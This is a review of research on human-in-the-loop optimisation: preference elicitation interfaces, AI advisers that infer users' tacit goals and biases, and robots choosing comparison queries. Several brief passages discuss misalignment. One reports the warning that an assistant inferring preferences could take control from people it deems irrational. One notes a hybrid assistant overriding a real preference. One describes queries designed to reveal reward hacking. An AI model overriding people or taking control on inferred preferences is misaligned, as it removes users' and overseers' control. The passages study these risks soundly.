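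The optimiser group rated their agency (how far they felt they were doing the designing) and their ownership of the result much lower. Satisfaction and confidence did not differ significantly. One designer said it "felt like working for the AI", and two said the AI should take responsibility for the outcome. Lower effort and lower agency probably have the same cause here, because the optimiser chose which designs to try and the designers were left to test them by touch. Chan and colleagues conclude that this kind of search can help novices when agency is not critical.

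### Ideas with no way in, and proposals that get worse

By the later rounds many designers had ideas of their own. One wanted a smaller gap between the vibration and the touch, but the optimiser never proposed it. Another wanted to skip settings that obviously wouldn't work, since each formal test took about two minutes. The optimiser accepted only measured speed and overshoot, so neither designer could enter these ideas.

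People who understand an optimiser may still steer it towards their own ideas by giving false answers. Colella, Daee and colleagues (2020), in *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization*, showed 21 people a curve while an algorithm asked them for the curve's height at one point after another. Participants who understood the algorithm deliberately gave false heights to push it towards the peak, and it found the peak significantly faster. However, they could see the whole curve. A designer with a mistaken hunch could push the search the wrong way by the same means, because the algorithm would treat the false answers as accurate.

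Designers also expected each proposal to improve on the last, and they were confused when one was worse. Some thought the optimiser was broken, while one wondered whether poor performance in the tests had caused the bad proposal. In fact, an optimiser that is working properly will often propose something it expects to be worse. A common acquisition function, expected improvement, scores an untried option by the average amount by which it would beat the best result so far, counting any shortfall as zero:

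$$\mathrm{EI}(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,f(x)-f(x^{+}))\big]$$

Here *x*⁺ is the best option so far. Suppose it scored 70 out of 100. The model predicts 70 for a similar design, with a standard deviation of 2, and 60 for an unfamiliar one, with a standard deviation of 20. The expected improvement is 0.8 for the similar design and 4.0 for the unfamiliar one, so the optimiser proposes the unfamiliar design even though it has a 69% chance of scoring below the current best. Chan and colleagues used a two-objective version of this rule. They suggest telling designers whether a proposal is meant to explore or to refine, which would at least stop them blaming themselves.

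### Opinions that no utility function fits

The computer could measure the virtual hand's objective. When an optimiser has to rely on people's opinions, the way it asks for them matters as well. Ou, Mayer and colleagues tested six ways of asking in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, written in 2022 and published in October 2026. They were concerned with three faults in people's answers, each of which breaks a different assumption of the optimiser's model.

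A person's choices can be intransitive, meaning that they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function can represent these preferences, because A's utility would have to be greater than itself. Yet a person can choose this way without making a mistake. Suppose someone compares photos two at a time on brightness, colour and contrast, and prefers the photo that wins on more counts. If three photos rank A, B, C on brightness, B, C, A on colour, and C, A, B on contrast, the person will always choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. The standard preference model fits these answers best by giving all three photos the same utility. It therefore predicts a 50% chance of either choice in each pair, although the person always chooses the same way. Collecting more answers reduces the model's uncertainty without correcting this error.

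*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) lists three causes of inconsistent preferences: conflicting criteria, differences too small to notice, and errors in judging how good an option is. The usual noise term suits only the errors. In *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, Chau, González and Sejdinovic (2020) drop the requirement that one utility function rank all the options, so their model can represent cycles. They found signs that unrankable preferences are very common in real data. But when options form a cycle, there is no best one among them for an optimiser to find.

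A person may also have no preference to report. A tie means that two options are about equally good, whereas "I don't know" gives no information about either. The standard model assumes that the person always has a preference, so it cannot represent the second answer. A person who has to choose anyway may pick at random, and the model treats the pick as evidence. In the earlier example of three gaits, one choice moved two comfort estimates 0.43 apart, and a random choice would have moved them just as far. *Projective Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2020) therefore argues that an algorithm should choose questions partly for how easily a person can answer them. *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (2023) simulated answers that reflected several conflicting utilities, and found that allowing two options to be called incomparable worked better than forcing a choice.

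Ratings can drift as a user sees more summaries. A user might give the first decent summary 70 out of 100, see some better ones, and then give an equally decent summary 55. Because the model treats the scale as fixed, it ranks the earlier setting higher, and the optimiser searches near it. Comparing two summaries side by side avoids this, because the user judges both by the same standard. Comparisons from different rounds still need an option in common so that the model can relate one round to another.

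### Six ways to ask

Ou and colleagues analysed data from 360 people. Half tuned a program that summarises news articles, and the other half tuned a photo filter. Each person used one interface on three articles or photos. The settings shown in the first four rounds were nearly random. From the fifth round, an optimiser chose the settings, and people could stop when satisfied or continue up to 20 rounds in total. Every interface had an "I don't know" option.

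| Interface | Effort | Ties and "I don't know" | Estimated utility of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate one option | Most rounds | Cannot record a tie | Lower than ranking with distances in both tasks |
| Choose from a pair, or call a tie | Short rounds | Fewer ties than in rankings that allow them | Highest of the comparison methods for text, lower than ranking with distances for photos |
| Rate several options | Longer rounds, but less time per option than rating one | Fewer ties than ranking with distances | Lower than ranking with distances for photos |
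| Rank several, no ties | Longer rounds | Many "I don't know" answers for text | Slightly lower than ranking with distances for photos |
| Rank several, ties allowed | Longer rounds | More ties than pairs | Slightly lower than ranking with distances for photos |
| Rank several on a scale from "terrible" to "excellent" (ranking with distances) | Longer rounds | Most ties | Highest for photos |

In the text task, people who had to rank without ties answered "I don't know" about six times as often as people who could use ties. Ou and colleagues did not count preference cycles, so their experiment is better evidence about missing preferences than about intransitive ones.

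They recommend ranking with distances, which combines a comparison with a rating, and report that it gave the highest utility in both tasks. Their statistics support that result only for photos. For text, pairs had considerably higher utility, and the other rankings did about as well. The optimiser estimates this utility itself, so it is a weak measure of whether the photos or summaries improved. Satisfaction mostly did not differ between ranking with distances and the other comparison methods, but in the photo task people felt they had given clearer feedback with it than with pairs (about 83 versus 69 out of 100).

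The experiment may have understated the benefits of interfaces that allow ties. The optimisers for pairs and rankings did not model ties or "I don't know" answers, so Ou and colleagues discarded both. People using the recommended interface expressed the most ties, and the algorithm used none of them.

### Optimisers that take instructions

Designers lose agency when they only answer an optimiser's questions, even if their feedback is collected in a better way. One remedy is to let them mark off parts of the design space that they think contain no good designs. *Cooperative Multi-Objective Bayesian Design Optimization* reports that such a system produced designs comparable to those from an optimiser working alone, did so more efficiently, and kept designers much more engaged.

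*Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (Niwa, Koyama and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets designers guide an optimiser by typing requests. In each round, Bayesian optimisation generates eight promising designs, and a language model picks the one that best fits the request and explains why. Designers can also adjust the design themselves with sliders. Eighteen people with experience related to interface design tried this system, as well as a purely manual one and a purely optimiser-led one, on three simulated web apps.

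The typed requests restored participants' sense of agency to about the level of manual design, and 12 of the 18 participants preferred this system. The optimiser working alone still found better designs. The cooperative system's results tended to be better than manual ones, but not significantly. Niwa and colleagues suggest that following a request often means skipping the candidate that the acquisition function scores highest. The comparison also favoured the optimiser, because it used formulas instead of user tests and each objective had a single smooth peak.

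In a second study, 12 people compared typing requests with marking off forbidden regions. Typing was less work, and eight people preferred it, but the forbidden regions gave a stronger sense of agency. Design quality did not differ significantly, and neither did trust, even though only the language system explained its choices. Some participants could not tell whether the language system was following their instructions, whereas a forbidden region was visible on the screen. Sometimes the system could not follow them. For example, a request to get one objective above 80 fails if none of the eight candidates does so. A more capable language model would not help, because it can only choose among those eight.

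Across both studies, 170 of the 187 requests designers entered in the text box named a result they wanted, such as higher accuracy, and only 31 named a parameter.

In that system the language model picks the next test, but the designer's words never change the optimiser's model of what is good. *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses words to learn the goal itself. A language model reads everything the user has written and judges, for many pairs of past results, which one the user would prefer. A Gaussian process learns from these judgements as if they were the user's own choices. One sentence about what matters most can settle many comparisons, including some nobody has thought to ask about. Averaged over ten test problems, one message per round did as well as 8 to 16 pairwise comparisons or exact scores, especially in the early rounds.

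The users in these tests were also language models, and Kobalczyk and colleagues had given them a written description of the utility function, so they could always say what they wanted. A person who can't put their goal into words might do better with comparisons.

Designers may also want to control how much each kind of evidence counts. *Integrating Multi-Source Feedback in Computational Design* (Fernandes Junior, Langerak and colleagues, 2026) presents Muse, a tool that fits a separate model to each source, such as the designer's own ratings and a simulated user. Muse combines the models' predictions using weights that the designer sets, and shows where the models disagree. A design that one source scores 0.9 and another scores 0.1 has the same average as a design that both score 0.5, but only the first needs a closer look. Participants in a small design exercise reported feeling more confident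 and flexible.

### Practising on simulated users

Steering does not improve the optimiser's first proposals, which are poor because it has almost no information at that stage. In *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models*, Liao, Belo and colleagues (2026) address this by first training the optimiser on simulated people. They simulated typists using established models of how fast people point and how often they miss, with settings fitted to data from five real people. They then used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to choose which keyboard size to try next, generating new simulated typists throughout training.

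A real user may be unlike any of the simulated typists, so from the fourth round the system checks how surprising the person's results are, given what those typists did. The more surprising the results, the more weight the system gives to ordinary expected improvement.

Twelve people typed in virtual reality using this method and two others that learn from earlier real users, with ten rounds for each. The new method outperformed one of the others in the second round and both in the third. By about the sixth round all three had reached similar results, and there was no significant difference overall. Participants also reported no difference in workload. A two-round head start could still matter for a keyboard, because users have to readjust every time its size changes.

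The simulated typists modelled how people type, but not what a particular person values. Liao and colleagues set the goal themselves, weighting speed at 70% and accuracy at 30%. Their system can accept other weights without retraining, but someone has to supply them.

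## A trip-planning adviser that infers a tacit goal

Liao and colleagues could set the goal for their keyboard themselves, because everyone wants to type quickly and accurately. Someone planning a day in a foreign city has no such simple goal. De Peuter, Oulasvirta and Kaski (2021) use this trip as their example of a design problem in *Toward AI Assistants That Let Designers Design*. Before seeing what the city offers, the visitor can hardly say how many museums they will put up with, or whether another would be fine after some shopping.

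De Peuter and colleagues argue that designers in every field work out what they want by trying things. A tool that collects the goal first and then computes the best design therefore asks for the goal before the designer has worked it out. Asking about preferences is slow, because a complicated goal can take hundreds of questions to identify. A tool might be able to infer a tourist's goal from other people's choices, but too few engineers design pedestrian suspension bridges to provide enough data.

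In their alternative, AI-assisted design, an assistant recommends changes and the designer decides whether to make them. When the assistant suggests adding the Eiffel Tower to a trip, it shows a map of the resulting trip, its length and its cost, so the visitor can judge the change without having to imagine it. If the assistant has guessed the goal wrongly, the visitor can correct it by rejecting the suggestion. Designers also keep the control they lose when an optimiser chooses every test.

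### One recommendation at a time

In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski (2022) turned this proposal into a method called AI-advised decision-making. "Zero-shot" means that the assistant starts with no data about this user's goal or biases.

In their trip problem there are 100 sights and a limit of 12 hours. The user adds or removes one sight at a time, and the software puts the chosen sights in the order that needs the least walking. Each sight belongs to some of 20 topics. The value of a trip *s* is

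$$f(s)=\frac{\sum_{i\in s} d_i\,m_i}{720}\times w(c)$$

Here *d*ᵢ is the length of a visit in minutes, *m*ᵢ is the share of the sight's topics that the user likes, and 720 is the number of minutes in 12 hours. The factor *w*(*c*) falls from 1 towards 0 as the total admission cost *c* rises. The assistant knows this formula, but not which topics the user likes or how much the user is willing to pay.

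It also doesn't know the user's biases. About half of the users in the experiment had an "anchoring" bias, which made them refuse to consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. Each round has three steps:

1. The assistant recommends adding or removing a particular sight.
2. The user follows the recommendation, makes a different change or does nothing.
3. The assistant uses the user's action to update a joint belief, which gives a probability to every combination of goal and biases.

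The update relies on a two-stage choice model. The user first thinks of a change *a* without help, with probability

$$p_1(a)\propto p(a)\,e^{\beta_1 Q(a)}$$

where *Q*(*a*) is the value the user expects from making that change and continuing from there, and *p*(*a*) is any prior tendency to choose it. The user then compares this idea with the recommendation *a*′ and may switch to it. This second choice follows the usual logistic model for comparisons, with *Q* in place of utility and a separate rationality parameter, β₂. De Peuter and Kaski made β₂ ten times as large as β₁ in the trip experiment, because comparing two options is easier than searching through all of them. Suppose that β₁ is 2, β₂ is 20, and one change is worth 0.1 more than another. Searching alone, the user picks the better change only 1.2 times as often as the worse one. If the assistant recommends the better change to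 a user who has picked the worse one, the user switches 88% of the time. Advice helps such a user because they are poor at finding good changes but good at recognising them.

A small example shows why the belief has to cover goals and biases together. Suppose the assistant assigns a 50% chance to the user liking art and, independently, a 50% chance to the user being anchored. It recommends an art museum across town. Anchored users always decline. Other users accept 90% of the time if they like art and 10% of the time if they don't. This user declines. The assistant then recommends an art museum close to the route, where anchoring makes no difference, and the user accepts.

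| Assistant's belief | At the start | After the user declines the distant museum | After the user accepts the nearby museum |
|---|---|---|---|
| User likes art | 50% | 37% | 84% |
| User is anchored | 50% | 67% | 85% |
| User likes art, if the assistant ignores anchoring | 50% | 10% | 50% |

An assistant that ignores anchoring treats the two responses as contradictory and ends up where it began. The joint belief explains both of them.

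### Planning over possible users

A recommendation is informative if different kinds of users would respond to it differently. The nearby museum is informative because 90% of people who like art would accept it and only 10% of other people would. But the assistant also has to plan a good trip, so it needs to weigh what it would learn from a recommendation against how the recommendation would affect the trip.

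The assistant does this with a tree search, running 750,000 simulations before each recommendation in the trip experiment. Each simulation draws one possible user, with particular tastes and biases, from the assistant's current belief. The assistant tries a recommendation on this simulated user, the choice model generates a response, and the trip changes accordingly. The assistant then tries a second recommendation, scores the result with that user's reward function, and adds the score to a running average for the recommendations it tried. Later simulations concentrate on recommendations with high averages, but the search keeps returning to those it has tried less often. After the search, the assistant gives the real user the recommendation with the highest average.

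These averages include the value of learning because the tree branches according to what the user does. Simulated users who decline the distant museum go down a different branch from those who accept it. Most of those who decline are anchored or uninterested in art, roughly in the proportions Bayes' rule would give. The search can therefore find a good second recommendation for each branch.

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, isolated this effect in a simulated task with two possible goals and two proposals. A planner that updated its belief after each imagined response reached the right goal in 81.5% of 200 runs. A planner that looked equally far ahead but kept its belief fixed did so in 55.5%. Only the first planner began with a low-value proposal that would reveal the user's preference, and it did so in every run.

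The same paper adds another reason for rejecting a good proposal, which is that the user can't easily evaluate it. A programmer may turn down a sweeping rewrite of their code because checking it would take too long. In the model, the user accepts with probability

$$P(\text{accept})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa\,[\Delta V-\rho\,g(d)]}}$$

where Δ*V* is the gain in value, *d* is the size of the change, *g* converts size into difficulty, ρ measures how much difficulty puts this user off, and κ measures how consistently the user responds. Small changes reveal little about ρ because they are easy for everyone to check, and enormous ones reveal little because nearly everyone rejects them. Zhu and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the most informative size is always one that the user will probably reject. If κ is 1, ρ is 0.5, *g*(*d*) is *d*² and the gain equals *d*, the user accepts half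 of all proposals of size 2. Proposals of about size 3 are three times as informative about ρ, although the user accepts fewer than one in five of them.

In a second simulated task, the goal lay at the end of one of four branches, and proposals far from the current position were hard to evaluate. The planner that looked two proposals ahead reached the goal in 51.5% of runs. A planner that inferred the same facts about the user but considered only the next response reached it in 21.5%. The advantage disappeared when distant proposals were easy to evaluate.

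### Trips and inventories

De Peuter and Kaski tested their adviser only on simulated users. For the trip problem, they generated 75 users with randomly drawn tastes and compared the adviser with three assistants that automated the planning. The first watched the user plan for a while, inferred the user's goal and biases, and then took over. The second asked the user to compare pairs of complete trips, chosen for their expected information gain, before taking over. The third planned the trip from the start but could hand control back for a step when it was unsure. Each action or answer from the user counted as one interaction.

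From the 18th interaction onwards, users with an adviser had significantly better trips than users of any automated alternative. Advice was less effective earlier because the trip started empty and users added one sight at a time, while an automated planner could fill the whole day by itself. A hybrid assistant that could either give advice or edit the trip directly did significantly better than the alternatives from the eighth interaction onwards.

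The adviser's estimate of the goal was only slightly better than those of the automated planners, and De Peuter and Kaski doubt that this explains much of its advantage. They attribute more of it to the user's ability to ignore a bad recommendation, whereas a bad automated change goes straight into the trip. Errors were common. Twenty topics allow more than a million combinations of likes and dislikes, but the assistant considered only 1,024 candidate users, so the true goal was rarely among them. Late in the runs, every method had little uncertainty left about the goal, but its estimate was still well off.

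Modelling the anchoring bias also helped. After 11 interactions, the full adviser did significantly better than versions that assumed either all users or no users were anchored. It identified which users were anchored with 95% accuracy after two interactions. The bias made little difference at first, because users preferred attractive sights nearby anyway.

The other problem was managing an inventory of three products. In each of 50 periods, the user decides how much of each product to make before knowing the demand. Unsold goods cost money to store, and running out drives customers away. The simulated users planned with a single figure for demand, which was too high for optimists and too low for pessimists. The experiment had 20 runs.

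| Who decides | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| User alone | 123.7 |
| Assistant, with the option of handing back control | 163.1 |
| User for ten periods, then assistant | 165.6 |
| User and assistant (hybrid) | 175.0 |
| User, with advice that assumes no bias | 175.5 |
| User, with advice that allows for an inferred bias | 185.5 |
| Assistant that knows the true reward function | 187.6 |

With advice, users did almost as well as an automated system given their exact goal. Inferring the bias accounts for about half of the adviser's 20-point lead over the best automated alternative.

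The hybrid did worse than advice over the whole run but made better use of the user's time. For the same number of user decisions, it was significantly ahead of every other method from the 19th decision until the adviser overtook it at the 50th. When users could spare very little time, automating without consulting them worked best. The hybrid's drawback is that a user cannot stop it from making a bad change directly.

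In both experiments, the simulated users followed the same choice model that the assistant used to interpret them, which is the main reservation about the results. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that they did not test what happens when this model is wrong. The safety of the advice depends on users rejecting bad suggestions, which simulated users do reliably but real people may not. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025), people chose investment funds with the help of AI assistants. An assistant that made recommendations helped them discover funds they hadn't considered, much as the two-stage model predicts. But one participant admitted giving the assistant more freedom than usual and thinking less about the decision.

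Kaski's group had tested a simpler form of user modelling on people in 2019. According to FCAI's *Designing AI that understands humans' goals better*, participants searched for a target word by judging whether each word the software presented was useful. They found the target faster when the software treated their answers as attempts to steer it. This is some evidence that modelling a real user's reasoning can help, but the participants were assigned their targets, so their goals were not tacit.

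### A dislike or a bias?

A user who rejects every sight more than 500 metres away may be anchored, or may hate walking. Both explanations predict the same responses to those recommendations, so the adviser cannot tell from the responses which is correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this problem is general. They describe a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p* that turns the reward function into behaviour π, so *p*(*R*) = π. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. A visitor who spends the day in museums may love museums and plan well, hate museums and get every decision exactly wrong, or want nothing and act from habit. More observation doesn't help, because the result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

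Preferring simple explanations isn't enough to rule out the odd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing both the reward function and the planner adds almost nothing to the program, so the explanation that a person hates museums and always chooses wrongly is about as simple as the explanation that they love museums and choose well. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though they don't prove, that a realistic account of human biases is more complicated than trivial explanations such as "this person wants whatever they do". An observer therefore needs assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, which they call normative assumptions.

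De Peuter and colleagues accept that this limits what an assistant can infer. They take the missing assumptions from psychology, in particular from computational rationality, a theory that explains apparent irrationality as the best a person can do with limited memory, attention and understanding. If the user model describes these limits correctly, the assistant can separate their effects from those of the goal. They add that an imperfect model can still be useful.

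This rules out the stranger explanations, since no psychologist would propose a visitor who gets everything exactly wrong. It doesn't show whether a user is anchored or hates walking, because both are ordinary. If the assistant only gives advice, confusing the two does little harm, because recommending distant sights is pointless in either case. The hybrid assistant, however, can add distant sights itself when an anchored user refuses them. If the user actually hates walking, it has overridden a real preference. Armstrong and Mindermann warn of a larger version of this danger, in which an assistant that tries to satisfy a person's inferred preferences has a reason to take control from anyone it considers irrational.

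Inferring a bias is much easier when the goal is known. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) simulated people who had to look at an object in one room of a maze, remember it, and walk to the matching exit. An observer knew the maze and the reward for reaching the right exit, and had to infer only how quickly each person forgot. Its average error fell by 90% within 45 steps. In one run, though, it was slow to distinguish a 40% chance of forgetting at each step from a 60% chance, because the two led to similar behaviour. An assistant that used these estimates learned to leave people with good memories alone, remind moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and give directions to those who would forget the reminder.

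### When each side controls one variable

Sometimes the assistant controls part of the decision and the user controls the rest. In the chess variant Hand and Brain, one partner names a type of piece and the other chooses a move with a piece of that type. The first player has to anticipate the second, because naming a good piece doesn't help if the partner then moves it badly.

In *Cooperative Bayesian Optimization for Imperfect Agents*, Khoshvishkaie, Mikkola and colleagues (2024) studied the same situation in a search for the highest point of an unknown function *f*(*x*, *y*). In each round, the assistant chooses *x*, the user sees it and chooses *y*, and both see the noisy result. The assistant knows the user's goal, unlike in the trip problem, but has to infer what the user believes about the function and how the user searches.

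It models the user's belief as a Gaussian process. People often change their minds less than Bayes' rule says they should, so the model mixes the old belief with the correctly updated one:

$$\text{new belief}=\alpha\times\text{old belief}+(1-\alpha)\times\text{Bayesian update}$$

The user learns perfectly from new results at α = 0 and ignores them all at α = 1. A second parameter describes how strongly the user favours values of *y* whose results are uncertain. The assistant estimates both parameters from the user's choices and plans with a tree search like the trip adviser's. It may choose an *x* that looks second best if the user is likely to respond with a good *y*.

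Khoshvishkaie and colleagues tested this on four types of simulated user, with 20 rounds per search and a highest possible score of 100. Teams with the planning assistant averaged about 77, compared with 69 for teams with a "greedy" assistant and 64 when *x* was chosen at random. The greedy assistant ignored the user and chose the *x* of the point it estimated to be best. It did better in the early rounds but tended to get stuck on a lower peak. A single optimiser that controlled both variables reached 89, so sharing control still lowered the score considerably.

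When neither partner knew anything about the function at the start, the greedy assistant scored slightly higher than the planner, 72 to 70. Telling the planning assistant the user's true parameters and prior knowledge changed its average score by less than five points and sometimes lowered it. A rough model of the user may therefore be enough for this task, and much of the benefit may come from planning ahead. The assistant needed about a minute for each choice, which the researchers considered too slow to use with real people.

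### Goals that form along the way

De Peuter and colleagues argue for giving advice partly because goals develop during design, and they criticise other methods for assuming that preferences stay the same. But in their demonstration, they drew each simulated designer's goal at random and kept it fixed. Over 200 runs of up to 100 changes, simulated designers who received recommendations improved their trips faster and ended with better trips than those working alone. De Peuter and Kaski likewise assumed that the user knows the goal from the start but can't state it. These results therefore apply to tacit goals, not to goals that form during design.

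Their formula for the value of a trip also can't represent the visitor's question about museums, because it adds up the enjoyment of each sight separately. Apart from its effect on time and cost, a fifth museum is worth as much as the first. If a visitor happily adds four museums but declines a fifth because four are enough for one day, the assistant can only infer that the visitor made a mistake, has a bias or likes museums less than it had estimated.

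## Robots that choose which behaviours to compare

The trip adviser had to infer its user's goal from the recommendations the user followed. A robot can learn a person's goal more directly by showing them two ways of doing a task and asking which is better. This helps with tasks that people find hard to demonstrate or score, such as an aggressive driving manoeuvre.

A trajectory is everything the robot does in one attempt at a task. Designers summarise each trajectory ξ as a list of numbers Φ(ξ), known as its features. For a simulated car, *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) uses seven features, including speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane. The reward function is usually a weighted sum:

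$$R_w(\xi)=w\cdot\Phi(\xi)$$

Learning the goal then means learning the weights *w*. The robot assumes that people choose between trajectories according to the logistic choice model, and it updates its belief about *w* by Bayes' rule. Unlike the result of a search for one comfortable gait, the learned weights can be reused to score manoeuvres in traffic the robot has never encountered.

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had the robot design each comparison itself. Their algorithm computed pairs of trajectories that a real car could follow among other moving cars, and looked for the pair where the person's answer would rule out the largest volume of possible reward weights. In a driving simulator, it found the right weights faster than methods that didn't choose their queries or didn't create new trajectories for them.

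### A perfect score for a useless question

When the robot applies Bayes' rule to an answer *a*, the probabilities of all the weightings add up to only *P*(*a*) before it rescales them, so the answer has removed a volume of 1 − *P*(*a*). Averaged over the possible answers, a query *Q* removes

$$V(Q)=\sum_a P(a\mid Q)\,[1-P(a\mid Q)]=1-\sum_a P(a\mid Q)^2$$

With two options, this score cannot exceed one half, and it reaches one half whenever the robot considers both answers equally likely. If the robot shows the same trajectory twice, every weighting predicts a 50% chance of either answer, so the answer halves the probability of every weighting, and rescaling restores the original belief. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that such a query always gets the highest possible score. Volume removal had worked in practice only because the optimisation software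 tended to settle on a different query that scored well compared with similar ones and was more informative.

They proposed using information gain instead. An answer tells the robot as much about the weights, on average, as the weights would tell it about the answer. The expected information gain can therefore also be written as

$$I(Q)=H(a\mid Q)-\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H(a\mid w,Q)\big]$$

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's weights, which is high when the person finds the options hard to tell apart. A query therefore scores well when the robot can't predict the answer but the person would be sure of it. If the two trajectories are identical, both terms equal one bit, so the information gain is zero, its lowest possible value.

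Suppose a robot car considers three kinds of passenger equally likely. A brisk passenger gives speed a weight of 2 and distance from other cars a weight of 0. A balanced passenger gives each a weight of 1, and a cautious one gives speed 0 and distance 2. The robot can ask about any of these pairs:

| Trajectory A compared with B | Brisk passenger picks A | Balanced passenger picks A | Cautious passenger picks A | Volume removed | Information gain |
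|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 0.1 units faster, 0.1 closer to other cars | 55% | 50% | 45% | 0.50 | 0.005 bits |
| 2 units faster, 2 closer | 98% | 50% | 2% | 0.50 | 0.58 bits |
| 2 units faster, 6 closer | 98% | 2% | 0% | 0.44 | 0.83 bits |

The last pair is the best question. The probability of "brisk" rises from 33% to 98% if the passenger picks A and falls to 1% if the passenger picks B. Yet volume removal ranks this pair below the first three, which it ranks equally.

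The second pair shows a more common problem than exact duplicates. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that is learning how fast to move its arm and treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. Volume removal may lead it to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, because that question divides the possible speeds in half, but nobody can see the difference between those two speeds.

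Robots that choose queries by information gain lose little by choosing them one at a time. Bıyık and colleagues proved that, with a finite set of possible queries, this greedy method collects at least 95% of the information in the best possible sequence if it asks about three times as many queries. They also derived a stopping rule, in which the robot subtracts a penalty from each query's information gain and stops when the result is negative for even the best query. However, the penalty has to be in bits, and the rule does not account for whether the information would change what the robot does.

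### How easy people found the questions

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two criteria on four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, a car, a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and an arm that reaches past obstacles. For each task, they created 100 simulated users with random weights. Information gain recovered the weights faster on all four tasks, and the users made fewer mistakes, especially on the early questions.

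Allowing the answer "about equal" helped with both criteria. It also stops volume removal from rating a pair of identical trajectories as the best query, because the robot can now predict the answer. In three of the tasks, the robot learned faster when it used the "about equal" answers than when it discarded them. The later exoskeleton trials discarded these answers.

They then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a real Fetch robot, which has a single arm on a wheeled base. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each criterion, in random order and without knowing which criterion had chosen which question. After each question, they rated how easy it was to choose, from 1 to 7. People found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, volume removal also produced significantly more pairs that people could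 not tell apart.

At the end of the simulations, each person saw one trajectory planned with the weights learned from each criterion, and people significantly preferred the one based on information gain. This is better evidence than faster learning in simulation, where the users followed the robot's choice model exactly. But the researchers first asked participants to rank the features, described in plain language, to keep their answers consistent. Participants probably then judged by that list, so the study couldn't show what happens when someone cares about something that isn't on it.

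### Asking about imagined behaviour

A robot that learns only from feedback on what it has actually done can't learn that an accident is bad until it has had one. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, avoided this by having the user judge imagined behaviour. Their method, ReQueST, trains a model of the environment on recorded behaviour, then uses it to generate hypothetical trajectories. The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe instead of comparing two trajectories. Several neural networks learn to predict these labels, and together they serve as the reward function. When the user is satisfied, the robot plans with that function in the real environment.

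Ideally ReQueST would choose trajectories by their value of information, but it cannot calculate this without knowing where the robot will be used. It therefore generates a trajectory for each of four simpler objectives:

- **Uncertainty:** the networks disagree most about the labels.
- **High predicted reward:** this can reveal "reward hacking", in which the robot finds behaviour that its learned reward function scores highly but the user doesn't want.
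- **Low predicted reward:** this adds examples of danger, which ordinary data may lack.
- **Novelty:** the trajectory is as different as possible from those already labelled.

A purely hypothetical trajectory may be nonsense, so ReQueST chooses the trajectory τ that maximises

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

where *J* is one of the four objectives, *p*(τ) is how plausible the environment model considers the trajectory, and λ sets how much plausibility counts.

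Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users in three domains. In the first, a handwritten-digit classifier trained in an environment containing only 5 to 9, then was tested on 0 to 4. In the second, an agent crossed a square to reach a goal, starting far from a trap during training and right beside it in the test. The third was a car-racing video game in which the agent saw only images.

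ReQueST beat methods that asked only about real behaviour in all three tasks. In the navigation task, it learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. The other methods never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. High-reward queries also corrected a mistake in this task. The network had inferred from the first labels that moving up and to the right was good, so it gave high scores to positions well past the goal. ReQueST proposed those positions, the user labelled them neutral, and later high-reward queries moved to the goal itself.

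The best objective depended on the task. Removing the uncertainty queries did the most harm in navigation, whereas removing the low-reward queries did the most harm in car racing, where the agent otherwise saw few examples of leaving the road.

The navigation test was designed to favour ReQueST, because the other methods could hardly reach the trap during training. When the agent started from the same place in training and in the test, ReQueST did no better than the other methods, and sometimes worse. ReQueST also needs a model of the environment, and collecting data for that model by random exploration can be dangerous.

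Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, replaced both the simulated users and the random exploration with human contractors. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring a 3D arena while trying to avoid its edges. The researchers trained the environment model on recordings of this exploration and used it to generate videos. A contractor then spent 10 hours drawing curves to show how good each moment in the videos was. The resulting agent collected two of three apples on average. A conventional reinforcement-learning agent collected all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. Counting the contractors' falls, ReQueST's training involved 3 to 20 times fewer accidents.

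The contractors' curves rewarded being near an apple, so an agent that maximised this reward would have stayed beside one without eating it. Rahtz and colleagues had to program a bonus for eating apples.

### Newer ways to choose a robot's questions

Information gain has since become the standard baseline for new methods. Some work improves how the robot generates its options. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) tuned the controller of a simple wheeled robot and found that creating queries in a continuous space worked better than picking the best one from a sample. *CRED* (2026) designs both the trajectories and the environment in which they take place.

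Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving through Interaction*, identified a drawback of information gain. It favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the user can give easily, so the robot shows options that it currently scores equally but that differ greatly from each other. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the options that best meet both conditions lie across the middle of the feature space, where rewards are close to zero. Even a robot that has nearly worked out what its user wants will therefore keep showing mediocre behaviour, and the user will see no sign of progress.

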